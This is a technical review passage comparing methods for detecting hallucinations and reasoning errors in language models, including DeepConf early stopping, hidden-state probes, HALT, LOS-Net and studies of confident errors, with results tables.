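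Fu and colleagues average the score over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and summarize each chain in one of three main ways:

- **Lowest window:** the average score in the chain's weakest window.
- **Bottom 10%:** the mean of the weakest tenth of the windows.
- **Tail:** the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

Only the lowest window can be used to stop a chain early, because the other two measures need the finished chain. For each problem, the model first writes 16 complete chains, and the program records the confidence of each chain's lowest window. DeepConf sets its threshold so that the best 10% of these chains stay above it in the strict version, or the best 90% in the lenient version. The program then stops any new chain as soon as its current window falls below the threshold. It takes a vote among the surviving chains' answers, weighted by confidence. Sampling ends when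 one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or after 512 chains.

The table shows results for the strict version on math competition problem sets. The last column comes from a variant that always starts all 512 chains, so its savings come only from stopping low-confidence chains.

| Model and problems | Majority vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved | Saved by stopping chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME24 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% | 57% |
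| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 84.8% | 89.5% | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO25 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% | 31% |

The largest saving was 85%, for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME25, where accuracy also rose slightly, from 97.1% to 97.9%. In the Qwen examples, about half of the savings came from ending the vote early rather than from confidence. The accuracy gains are uncertain. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repetitions, but each set has only about 30 problems, so a gain of 5.8 points is less than two problems.

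The savings also show roughly how early the method stops a chain. If the strict threshold stops about nine in ten new chains, as designed, a stopped chain has run for about a third of its full length in DeepSeek-8B and about two thirds in Qwen3-32B.

Fu and colleagues also tested which part of a chain is most informative. For each confidence measure, they kept the 10% of chains that scored highest, took a vote among those chains' answers, and averaged the accuracy over 23 combinations of model and problem set.

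| Confidence measured over | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No confidence measure (majority vote) | 83.0% |
| First 10% of the chain | 81.9% |
| Whole chain | 83.9% |
| Weakest window of 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Weakest window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |
| Last 10% of the chain | 84.6% |

Confidence early in the chain was misleading, and confidence at the end was the most informative. Cochran similarly found that final answer entropy predicted better than most measures of how that entropy changed along the way. The window with the lowest confidence was nearly as informative as the end, which makes early stopping possible. But it beat the average over the whole chain by only half a point, so the evidence that local drops matter more than overall confidence is weak.

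The lowest window's confidence may also partly reflect length, because a minimum can fall but not rise as a chain gets longer, and wrong chains tend to be longer. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) shows that in two other 8-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Llama and Nemotron, correct chains soon settled at a high, stable confidence, while wrong ones went on longer and kept fluctuating. But length can't fully explain DeepConf's results, because tail confidence always covers the same number of tokens and did just as well.

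The method fails when a model is confidently wrong. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the highest confidence in their least confident window reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME25 from 82.6% to 77.9%. Confidence thresholds also failed to help on BixBench, a set of multiple-choice questions where refusing to answer is sometimes correct. According to *CoRefine* (2026), correct and mistaken refusals had heavily overlapping confidence levels.

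DeepConf's threshold also comes with no guarantee about how many good chains it will stop. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a stopping rule with a guarantee. Like CUSUM, the rule accumulates evidence, but its evidence is that further reasoning is pointless. If that evidence doesn't grow on average while reasoning is still useful, the chance of ever stopping wrongly stays below a level the user chooses, however long the chain runs. The rule doesn't test whether the latest step is false, however.

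### Why stopping chains is easier than finding an onset

DeepConf can work with a signal that would be far too weak for an alarm. Suppose 45 of 100 chains reach the right answer and the other 55 all reach the same wrong one. A poor detector that stops 40% of the wrong chains and 20% of the right ones leaves 36 right chains and 33 wrong ones, so the vote now gives the right answer despite the loss of nine right chains. A user reading a single answer has no others to fall back on and would see every false alarm.

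DeepConf also makes a fairer comparison, because it compares each chain with others that the same model wrote for the same problem, so differences in difficulty and writing style largely cancel out. An onset detector has to use one threshold for many kinds of text and detect something much rarer than a wrong chain on a hard problem.

Finally, DeepConf doesn't need to locate the error in a chain. In its tests, longer windows gave better results, because averaging over 2,048 tokens smooths out dips at individual words. That smoothing would hide the onset of a short hallucination, because an 11-token false passage makes up only about 0.5% of such a window.

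## Scalar summaries compared with richer signals on the same data

Confidence has been a weak signal so far, either because token probabilities contain little information about hallucination or because detectors discard most of that information when they reduce a response to one number. A scalar summary omits the order of the tokens, the probabilities of the other candidate tokens at each position, and the hidden states from which the model computed those probabilities. Comparing several detectors on the same labeled text roughly shows how much each omission matters.

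### Hidden states against 32 confidence statistics

Lu and colleagues collected reasoning chains from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some of the questions require combining several facts, and others are logic puzzles, such as working out the finishing order of a golf tournament. The Llama data contain 58,619 sentences, about 23 per chain, and 73% of the answers are wrong.

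Claude first compared each final answer with the correct one, then labeled the sentences knowing the result. If the answer was wrong, Claude had to find the sentence where the reasoning went wrong. A program removed chains with contradictory labels, such as a chain labeled as having recovered by the end despite a wrong answer. Human experts reviewed 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels.

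These labels rely on hindsight that a live detector doesn't have. They may also favor hidden states, which carry information about the question. Because chains with wrong answers always contain labeled errors, a probe could do well by learning which questions the model usually gets wrong. A classifier trained on the question alone, like Kazei's, would show how much this matters, but Lu and colleagues don't include one.

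To represent a sentence of L tokens, they take the hidden states h₁ to h_L from one layer and average them with weights that increase toward the end:

z = Σ αⱼ hⱼ, where αⱼ = e^((j−1)/(L−1)) / Σₖ e^((k−1)/(L−1))

The last token always gets *e* (about 2.7) times the weight of the first. In an eight-token sentence, the weights rise from 0.07 to 0.20, while a plain average would give every token 0.125. Later tokens get more weight because the model computes their hidden states with more of the sentence available. Lu and colleagues then scale the weighted average to length 1 and train a probe to predict whether the sentence introduces an error.

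The table shows the results for Llama. *Surprisal* is the negative log-probability of a token, so it is high when confidence is low.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 confidence statistics | 0.747 | 0.718 | 0.565 |
| Hidden state at the least confident token | 0.837 | 0.765 | 0.672 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.855 | 0.782 | 0.692 |
| Hidden states at the five least confident tokens | 0.860 | 0.786 | 0.699 |
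| Highest value in each position of the hidden states | 0.862 | 0.788 | 0.705 |
| All hidden states, weighted by surprisal | 0.866 | 0.790 | 0.705 |
| All hidden states, weighted toward the end | 0.878 | 0.804 | 0.724 |

The confidence statistics carry some signal, but every hidden-state input scores at least 0.09 higher in AUROC. Most differences among the hidden-state inputs are small compared with the main method's reported uncertainty of 0.016.

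The confidence classifier's F1 of 0.565 is barely above the 0.56 that flagging every sentence would score when 39% of sentences contain errors. If the test data have the same share of errors, accuracy and F1 together imply that the classifier caught about 47% of the wrong sentences and falsely flagged 13% of the correct ones, while the main method caught about 66% and falsely flagged 11%.

Confidence also did little to help decide which hidden states to look at. The hidden state at the least confident token did worse than the one at the last token, which is often a full stop. If a drop in confidence reliably marked the error, the least confident token would probably have done better. Weighting all tokens by surprisal worked well, but no better than taking the highest values regardless of confidence.

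Hidden states don't help every method, however. TTPD looks for a fixed direction in the hidden states that separates true from false statements. On the same Llama data, its AUROC was only 0.604, well below those of the confidence statistics.

### What the comparison leaves untested

Lu and colleagues tested the 32 statistics only on Llama. Their main method also worked on Qwen (0.867) and the distilled model (0.933), but there is no confidence classifier for either model to compare it with. The comparison would be more interesting on the distilled model, because it writes the longest chains and only 14% of its sentences contain errors.

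They also didn't test variance and trend separately. Removing the standard deviation and its ratio to the mean from the 32 numbers would have shown whether variance contributes anything beyond low average confidence. Removing the few features that depend on token order would have shown whether trend contributes anything. They didn't combine the 32 numbers with the hidden states either, so it is unclear whether confidence provides anything that a probe lacks.

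The comparison also gives the hidden-state probe more context than the confidence classifier. A model computes each hidden state from everything before it, so a probe may detect that the reasoning went wrong several sentences ago. The confidence classifier receives only the current sentence's probabilities. Those also depend on earlier text, but the classifier can't compare them with the probabilities in earlier sentences. Including statistics from previous sentences would make the test fairer and show any trend across steps.

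Lu and colleagues report separate measures for the onset of an error, but only for probes that judge whether the reasoning as a whole has gone off course. One measure is the jump in the probe's score at the first step labeled off course, and another is the number of steps before the score passes 0.5. In one example, Llama has to say when the philosopher who wrote "I think, therefore I am" lived, but digresses into a confused account of Descartes's birthplace. The score rises from 0.22 to 0.46 at the first wrong step and to 0.77 at the next, so the jump is 0.24 and the delay is one step. After Llama returns to the question, the score falls slowly and is still 0.71 at the eighth correct step.

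In the golf puzzle, the score first passed 0.5 twelve steps before the first labeled error, which Lu and colleagues call an early warning. But the label was probably late, because the sentence at that point already contains the false claim that two compatible clues contradict each other. So even carefully checked labels don't always mark where an error begins. None of the onset measures covers the confidence classifier, so we can't tell from the study whether variance or falling confidence responds when an error begins.

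### Twenty candidates per token, in order

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) tested how much information detectors can recover without hidden states. At each position, HALT uses the log-probabilities of the token in the text and the 19 most likely alternatives. It then calculates five further features.

| Added feature | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Mean of the 20 values |
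| Rank | Position of the chosen token among the candidates |
| Top-20 entropy | Entropy of the 20 probabilities, rescaled to add up to one |
| Rivals' entropy | The same without the chosen token |
| Change in decision entropy | Entropy of a yes-or-no choice with the chosen token's probability, minus its value at the previous token |

Rivals' entropy can distinguish cases where token confidence is identical. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.6 and two rivals have 0.2 each, the rivals' entropy is 0.69. If the rivals instead have 0.38 and 0.02, it is 0.20. The last feature measures sudden changes between neighboring tokens. If the chosen token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, decision entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693, a change of 0.368.

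A recurrent network processes these 25 numbers for each token in turn, updating an internal vector at each position. HALT runs one such network forward and another backward, so the vector at each position reflects the text on both sides. It then averages the vectors at the 15% of positions where they are largest and uses the result to classify the whole response. The network has about 5 million parameters, far fewer than the language model, but the backward pass can't start until the response is finished.

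Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 responses and tested it on 8,114. They took the responses from existing datasets and sorted them into ten groups, such as summarization, mathematics and code. Six of the groups were absent from the training data but influenced the choice of settings and cut-off. The responses came from various sources, and the researchers computed the probabilities by running them through Llama 3.1 8B. As with Itkin's TinyLlama, the signal therefore reflects how well another model predicts the text, not how certain the writer was.

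They score detectors by *macro-F1*, which calculates F1 once for hallucinated responses and once for sound ones, then averages the two.

| Input | Classifier | Overall macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response statistics | Decision trees | 0.418 |
| Whole-response statistics | Logistic regression | 0.430 |
| Ordered sequence | Forward recurrent network | 0.600 |
| Ordered sequence | Transformer | 0.618 |
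| Ordered sequence | Two-way recurrent network (HALT) | 0.670 |

The last row and the best whole-response classifier differ by 0.24. The forward network, whose internal vectors are computed without later text, scored 0.07 less than the two-way version, so the text after a token helps to classify it.

Response length doesn't explain HALT's result. Length alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, and HALT's scores separated hallucinated from sound responses at every length tested. A text classifier trained on the same responses, without any probabilities, reached a macro-F1 of 0.619. Much of what HALT detects is therefore predictable from the wording alone, and the log-probabilities improve macro-F1 by about 0.05.

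### Why the gap looks larger than it is

Guessing at random in proportion to the two classes gives a macro-F1 of 0.507, so the whole-response classifiers did worse than guessing. A badly placed cut-off is a more likely explanation than a lack of information in their inputs.

In the world-knowledge group, four single statistics, perplexity and three entropy measures, each had an average F1 of exactly 0.445. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the average surprisal, so it ranks responses by their mean log-probability.) A detector that flags every response gets the same score, because 80% of the group's test responses are hallucinated. Its F1 is 0.89 for hallucinated responses and 0 for sound ones. Each method used one cut-off for all ten groups, and in this group every response fell on the same side of it.

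By AUROC, which needs no cut-off, the gap is much smaller. The table gives results for RAGTruth.

| Detector | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.630 | 0.260 |
| Mean rivals' entropy | 0.663 | 0.372 |
| Mean change in decision entropy | 0.657 | 0.473 |
| HALT | 0.707 | 0.657 |

HALT beats mean entropy by 0.285 in macro-F1 but only 0.044 in AUROC. On FAVA, a set of answers to knowledge questions, its AUROC was 0.613, against 0.539 for the best of the scalar statistics. The ordered sequence is therefore better, but most of the 0.24 gap probably reflects how well each detector's cut-off carries over to new kinds of text, rather than information lost in the scalar summaries. This still matters in practice because a deployed detector needs a cut-off.

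One row in this table is a measure of trend, although Shapiro and colleagues don't describe it that way. Averaging the changes between neighboring tokens cancels everything except the endpoints:

mean change = (last decision entropy − first decision entropy) / (number of tokens − 1)

This crude trend had an overall macro-F1 of 0.480, the highest of the single statistics and above the logistic regression's 0.430. In mathematics it reached 0.670, not far below HALT's 0.727. But its AUROC was 0.657 on RAGTruth and 0.509 on FAVA, the latter close to chance. It also depends on the first and last tokens, whose confidence often has little to do with the content, and it shrinks toward zero in long responses. Its occasional success is therefore weak evidence that a steady decline in confidence accompanies hallucination.

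### Separating order from rival candidates

Shapiro and colleagues also varied the number of log-probabilities that HALT receives per token. With only one, the entropies carry no information, and HALT has essentially just the sequence of token confidences.

| Log-probabilities per token | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall macro-F1 | 0.593 | 0.635 | 0.658 | 0.661 | 0.670 |

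Replacing whole-response statistics with the sequence of confidences alone raised the score by 0.16, and adding the rival candidates raised it by another 0.08. Most of the second gain came from the first ten candidates, which usually hold well over 90% of the probability.

The 0.16 reflects more than token order. The sequence also preserves details that a few averages lose, such as how many tokens had very low confidence, and the network is far more flexible than logistic regression. Shuffling the tokens before giving them to the network would isolate the effect of order, but Shapiro and colleagues didn't run this test. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the token distributions for their instability score, its AUROC hardly changed, though a network trained on sequences could be more sensitive to order.

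HALT's feature ablation also suggests that the candidate tokens matter more than abrupt changes in confidence. The 20 raw log-probabilities alone scored 0.616, the five additional features alone scored 0.638, and both together scored 0.670. Of the five features, the entropy of the alternative tokens added the most, about 0.03, while the change in decision entropy added 0.01. These gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the features, and the smaller ones may be noise. In a separate analysis, the log-probability of the fifteenth alternative influenced HALT's output more than that of the chosen token.

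In *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner estimate of how much rival tokens' probabilities help. Their detector, LOS-Net, is a small transformer that uses the 1,000 highest probabilities at each position, along with the chosen token's probability and rank. On answers that the tested models had written themselves, they compared it with a version that uses only the chosen token's probability and rank. The table also includes the simplest scalar, mean token confidence, and all its figures are AUROCs.

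| Model and task | Mean confidence | Chosen token's sequence | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, Movies | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B, IMDB | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, Movies | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
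| Qwen2.5 7B, Movies | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IMDB | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

IMDB behaves differently from the other tasks, probably because the task is only to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A detector trained on thousands of near-identical answers can learn what the decisive token's probability looks like, whereas averaging over the whole answer dilutes that signal. A wrong answer is also more a classification error than an invented fact.

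On HotpotQA and Movies, where the models had to supply facts, the average AUROC rose from 0.67 for mean confidence to 0.71 for the chosen token's sequence and 0.76 for LOS-Net. Adding the rival candidates therefore raised AUROC by about 0.05. This may understate their contribution, because the chosen token's rank already reveals something about them. The rest of the gain reflects both the sequence and training, since the learned detectors had 10,000 labeled answers from the same task and mean confidence involves no training.

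LOS-Net also lost little performance when Bar-Shalom and colleagues reduced the 1,000 probabilities to as few as ten, which agrees with HALT's results. HALT scored higher than a rebuilt LOS-Net on HALT's own benchmark (macro-F1 of 0.670 against 0.613), but LOS-Net did better on HotpotQA and Movies when trained on those tasks. Each design did better on the data its developers chose, so neither comparison shows whether a recurrent network or a transformer is better.

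### Moving a detector to another model

A detector trained on one model's probabilities works poorly with another's. When Shapiro and colleagues tested the Llama-trained HALT detector on probabilities from Qwen2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. The Qwen-trained detector fell from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's probabilities, no better than guessing. The responses were the same in both cases, and only the model supplying the probabilities changed.

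They attribute the drop to differences in calibration, meaning how each model's confidence relates to its accuracy. One model may routinely give correct names a probability of 0.9 while another gives them 0.6. The cut-off may again be part of the problem. An AUROC would show whether the detector still ranked the responses well, but they report only F1 for this test.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also found that LOS-Net couldn't beat simple probability averages when moved to a new model without further training. After ten rounds of training on the new model's answers, done in less than a minute, it beat the best simple baseline in 15 of 18 transfers.

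Retraining HALT is also quick, taking 10 to 25 minutes on a single graphics processor. Separate versions for eight models from 360 million to 70 billion parameters scored between 0.593 and 0.670. Labeling the responses takes more work. Shapiro and colleagues could reuse their labels because every model read the same responses, but a developer who wants to monitor a new model's own answers needs someone to label those answers.

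Even with retraining, results can vary widely between models. On algorithmic problems, such as counting objects in a list, HALT scored 0.768 with Llama's probabilities and 0.327 with Qwen's, using the same responses and network design. A good score with one model is therefore weak evidence that HALT will score well with another.

### Internal access without better detection

LLM-Check uses a model's internals but still reduces each response to one number. One version measures how widely the response's hidden states spread out, using the logarithm of a determinant, a measure of volume. Another computes a similar score from the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Neither version needs training.

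On RAGTruth, LLM-Check reached an AUROC of 0.583 with attention and 0.572 with hidden states. HALT, using probabilities alone, reached 0.707, and even perplexity reached 0.630. On FAVA, however, the attention version of LLM-Check scored higher than HALT, at 0.682 compared with 0.613.

For three other datasets, Shapiro and colleagues took results for internal methods from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025). That study introduced TOHA, which measures how strongly a response's tokens connect to the prompt through a few selected attention heads. The table also includes two scalar baselines from the study's Llama 3.1 8B results, perplexity and the highest token entropy, which the HALT comparison leaves out.

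| Detector | What it uses | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA | Attention | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of several answers | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| HaloScope | Hidden states | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| LLM-Check | Internal states | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| HALT | Top-20 log-probabilities | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Highest token entropy | One number | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
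| Perplexity | One number | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

HALT had the highest AUROC on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but trailed TOHA, EigenScore and HaloScope on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage. The highest token entropy in an answer, a single number, beat HALT by 0.17 on CoQA and by 0.06 on XSum, a summarization dataset. HALT's training data included none of these datasets, and Shapiro and colleagues generated new answers to test it, so small differences mean little. But the 0.17 gap is hard to dismiss, and it is evidence against the idea that a sequence is always more informative than a scalar.

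Bazarova and colleagues ranked nine detectors across 21 combinations of model and dataset. TOHA came first with an average rank of 1.7, maximum token entropy came third at 3.6, and LLM-Check came last at 7.1. The difference between maximum token entropy and LLM-Check was statistically significant. Perplexity, also a scalar, came second to last, so the choice of scalar mattered at least as much as access to internals.

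Training also matters. Lu and colleagues trained a version of LLM-Check on their own labels to judge whether reasoning had gone off course. Its AUROC averaged 0.802 over all the steps of Llama's chains but fell to 0.569 at the last step, where the task is to judge the final answer.

Ordinary probes can also lose their advantage if they have few labels. With 100 labeled examples, a linear probe on Llama 2 13B had an average AUROC of 0.636 over five datasets. The highest token entropy had the same average.

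### How much the hidden state adds

The final layer's hidden state and the model's output weights determine the probability of every token. The 20 highest probabilities are a small part of that distribution, token confidence is one value from it, and a mean or variance combines many such values into one. Each reduction can only remove information, but a detector that uses less information may still do better if it is easier to train.

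The 0.13 AUROC difference between Lu and colleagues' main method and their confidence statistics therefore combines all three losses. The 32 numbers contain little information about order and none about rival candidates, so a detector like HALT or LOS-Net might close part of the gap without using hidden states. Subtracting the 0.05 that rival candidates added in LOS-Net from this difference would be misleading, because that gain was measured on short factual answers, not on sentences in long reasoning chains.

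A direct comparison would require training a probe and a probability-sequence detector on the same answers with the same labels. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shapiro and colleagues did this. The first study had no sequence detector, and the second compared HALT mainly with LLM-Check, which is too weak to show what information hidden states contain.

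## What hidden states reveal that token confidence does not

On Lu and colleagues' reasoning chains, a probe on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.747 for 32 confidence statistics. The confidence statistics may have done worse because token confidence mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Models also make some errors with high confidence, which leaves no dip or decline to detect.

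### What each stage can lose

The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, explains why each step in the chain from hidden states to probabilities, token confidences and a summary such as the variance can only lose information. It concerns mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the label (false or sound) and each stage depends only on the one before it, then

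I(Y; hidden states) ≥ I(Y; all probabilities) ≥ I(Y; token confidences) ≥ I(Y; summary)

When the model samples its tokens, the inequality holds only if the hidden-state detector also has access to the sampled token. Suppose a model gives a true name a probability of 0.9 and a false one 0.1. The hidden state before sampling is the same whichever name comes up, but a confidence of 0.1 shows that it was the false one. Most probes that monitor text have access to the sampled token because they read the hidden state at that token's own position, which the model computes after sampling it.

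Converting the final hidden state into token probabilities loses little information. In Qwen3-1.7B, the state's 2,048 numbers determine about 152,000 logits through known weighted sums, so one could in principle recover almost the entire state from all the probabilities at full precision. Most of the information is lost when a detector keeps only one of those probabilities and ignores which tokens the others belong to. Probes can also read earlier layers, which may contain information that is missing from the final layer.

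The inequality limits the best possible detector at each stage, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained probe will beat a confidence score. A probe has to learn how to combine the thousands of numbers in a hidden state from a limited set of labeled examples. A linear probe can also compute only a weighted sum of those numbers. Entropy is a nonlinear function of the same numbers, so it can beat a linear probe. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, for example, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.938 on short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.918 for a linear probe.

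The theorem also can't fully explain why probes work. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so the text contains at least as much information about the label as the hidden states do. An expert with unlimited time could judge the label from the text alone. Hidden states are useful because the model has already processed the text using what it learned in training, and a small classifier can use the result.

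That also limits what a probe can detect. If a model learned a wrong date from its training data, its hidden states may look much like those for a correct date. In *Position*, Geva Pipek (2026) argues that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by encoding more facts, and conjectures that models have inherent difficulty distinguishing facts they have encoded from those they haven't.

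### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

Suppose a model answers two questions, each with three plausible first tokens.

| Probability | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Britain | Peru |
| 0.35 | UK | Chile |
| 0.25 | United (Kingdom) | Bolivia |

If the answer to the first question is the United Kingdom, every option is right, but at most one option is right for the second. The most probable token has a confidence of 0.40 and the entropy is 1.08 in both cases, so no variance or slope computed from these numbers can distinguish the two questions. HALT couldn't distinguish them from this position alone either, because it receives the 20 highest probabilities without the tokens they belong to.

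Error detection can be much worse when confidence doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. If a model answers 100 questions of each kind, it might get all of the first kind right and only 40 of the second. If its confidence is the same for all 200 answers, confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that recognized only the kind of uncertainty would reach 0.86.

Yeom and colleagues measured the probability models gave to the correct answer in any accepted wording by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin it. In their Saint Basil's Cathedral example, the tokens that begin a correct answer have a total probability of 0.50, while "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, has 0.31. Greedy decoding still picks "Mos" because no single correct token has a higher probability. This measure requires the answer key, so it can't be used as a detector.

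For 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from nine chat models, the model gave a probability of at least 0.2 to the beginnings of the correct answer. It didn't necessarily have the right answer in all of these cases, because about 80% of these wrong answers started with a token that also fitted the correct one. A high probability for "Adam", for example, could be for Adam Smith or any other Adam.

*Semantic entropy* is a practical way to remove the effect of differences in wording. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. In the example above, the entropy would be 0 for the first question and about 1.08 for the second. The method takes more compute because the model has to generate the extra answers.

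### Errors without a dip

Wording can make correct text look uncertain. Measures of variance or decline in confidence also cannot detect false text that a model generates with consistently high confidence. If every token in an answer has a confidence between 0.93 and 0.97, the standard deviation is at most 0.02 whether the answer is true or false.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They selected questions that the model answered correctly every time, with both greedy decoding and sampling. They then asked them again in a slightly different context, such as a message from a child working on a school project, and collected the answers that were now wrong.

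The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in groups of equal size. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold.

"Certain" overstates the model's confidence in some of these cases, since the threshold for one Mistral model was a probability of 0.5. Some errors would also pass any threshold if the two groups overlapped at all. The better evidence is that the same errors recurred. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama's confident errors under two prompts. Of the confident errors that appeared under either prompt, 27% appeared under both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

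A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), put the share of confident errors at 9% to 43%. It also used *steering*, which means changing the hidden states while the model writes, to test whether the model's internal calculations could still lead to the right answer. Steering reduced errors by as much as 22% on questions the model had shown it could answer, and by less than 8% on the rest. So the hidden states can contain useful information even when the output is wrong, but using it is harder. A method based on probes trained specifically on confident errors outperformed existing methods by only 1% to 5% at reducing those errors.

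Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, counted confident errors without checking whether the model could have answered correctly. They called an error high-belief if its confidence exceeded the average for correct answers to the same set of questions. The table gives their results for TriviaQA, with confidence measured by the probability of the generated answer.

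| Model | Wrong answers | High-belief share of wrong answers | High-belief errors among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 31.7% | 14.6% |

On TriviaQA, the larger Llama and Qwen models made fewer high-belief errors than the smaller ones, but these errors made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 24% to 38% of the errors were high-belief. The larger Llama model made more high-belief errors on Natural Questions than the smaller one did, in 14.9% of all answers compared with 13.0%.

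Confidence is still somewhat related to truth in these data. If it were unrelated, errors would exceed the threshold as often as correct answers do, which is probably more than half the time because a few very low values pull the average down. Only a fifth to a third of the TriviaQA errors exceed it. But a detector that flagged every answer below the threshold would miss those errors and still flag many correct answers.

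Asking the model the same question again doesn't reliably expose these errors either. Xu and colleagues found that 53% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors on TriviaQA were high-belief when they measured belief by how often repeated answers agreed, compared with 32% when they measured it by token probability.

### How post-training changes confidence

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, tends to push token confidence toward 1. In one test by Simhi and colleagues, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. About 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Llama and Gemma showed similar changes. These results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that chat models choose among far fewer plausible tokens than base models do.

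Higher confidence doesn't by itself make errors harder to detect. If the confidence of correct answers rose too and every answer kept its rank, the AUROC would be unchanged. But a cut-off chosen for the base model would miss most errors in the chat model. The spread would also shrink, so a variance alarm would need a new threshold. The maximum standard deviation is 0.25 for confidences between 0.5 and 1, but only 0.05 for confidences between 0.9 and 1.

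After post-training, larger models spread less probability across different wordings of the correct answer, but they also give some wrong answers more probability relative to the correct one. Yeom and colleagues, who found that larger chat models are more confident in wrong first tokens, measured how the correct answer's probability was divided among its wordings in those cases. The most likely wording held 76% of that probability in the 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter version, so splitting between wordings no longer put the correct answer at a disadvantage. But the wrong token's probability grew from 1.13 to 1.45 times the correct answer's total.

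Hidden states don't seem to lose information in the same way. Yeom and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The probes' AUROC was higher for chat models than for base models at all four sizes they compared, by 0.08 on average.

### Probes for invented names and dates

*Real-Time Detection* provides the strongest evidence for reading hidden states during long answers. To develop a detector that could flag false details as a model wrote them, it labeled *entities* (names, dates, places, citations and similar details with clear boundaries in the text).

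Claude 4 Sonnet found the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labeled each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In another check, the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labeling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some disagreements between a detector and these labels are therefore due to labeling errors.

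The simpler detector is a linear probe, which gives each token a score of

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training also allows for errors that cover only part of an entity. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the probe doesn't have to give "born" a high score.

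The second detector adds LoRA, a set of small trainable changes to the model's own weights. These changes make false entities stand out more in the hidden states, so a LoRA probe can be more accurate than a linear probe, which has to use the hidden states as they are. LoRA may also change what the model writes, so the researchers tested a penalty for altering the model's token probabilities. With that penalty, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.890 on long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, without reducing the quality of the model's writing.

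The table gives the AUROC of both probes and three uncertainty scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact has prompts for long, detailed answers on many subjects, HealthBench has medical questions, and MATH has math problems.

| Task and model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
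| LongFact, 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
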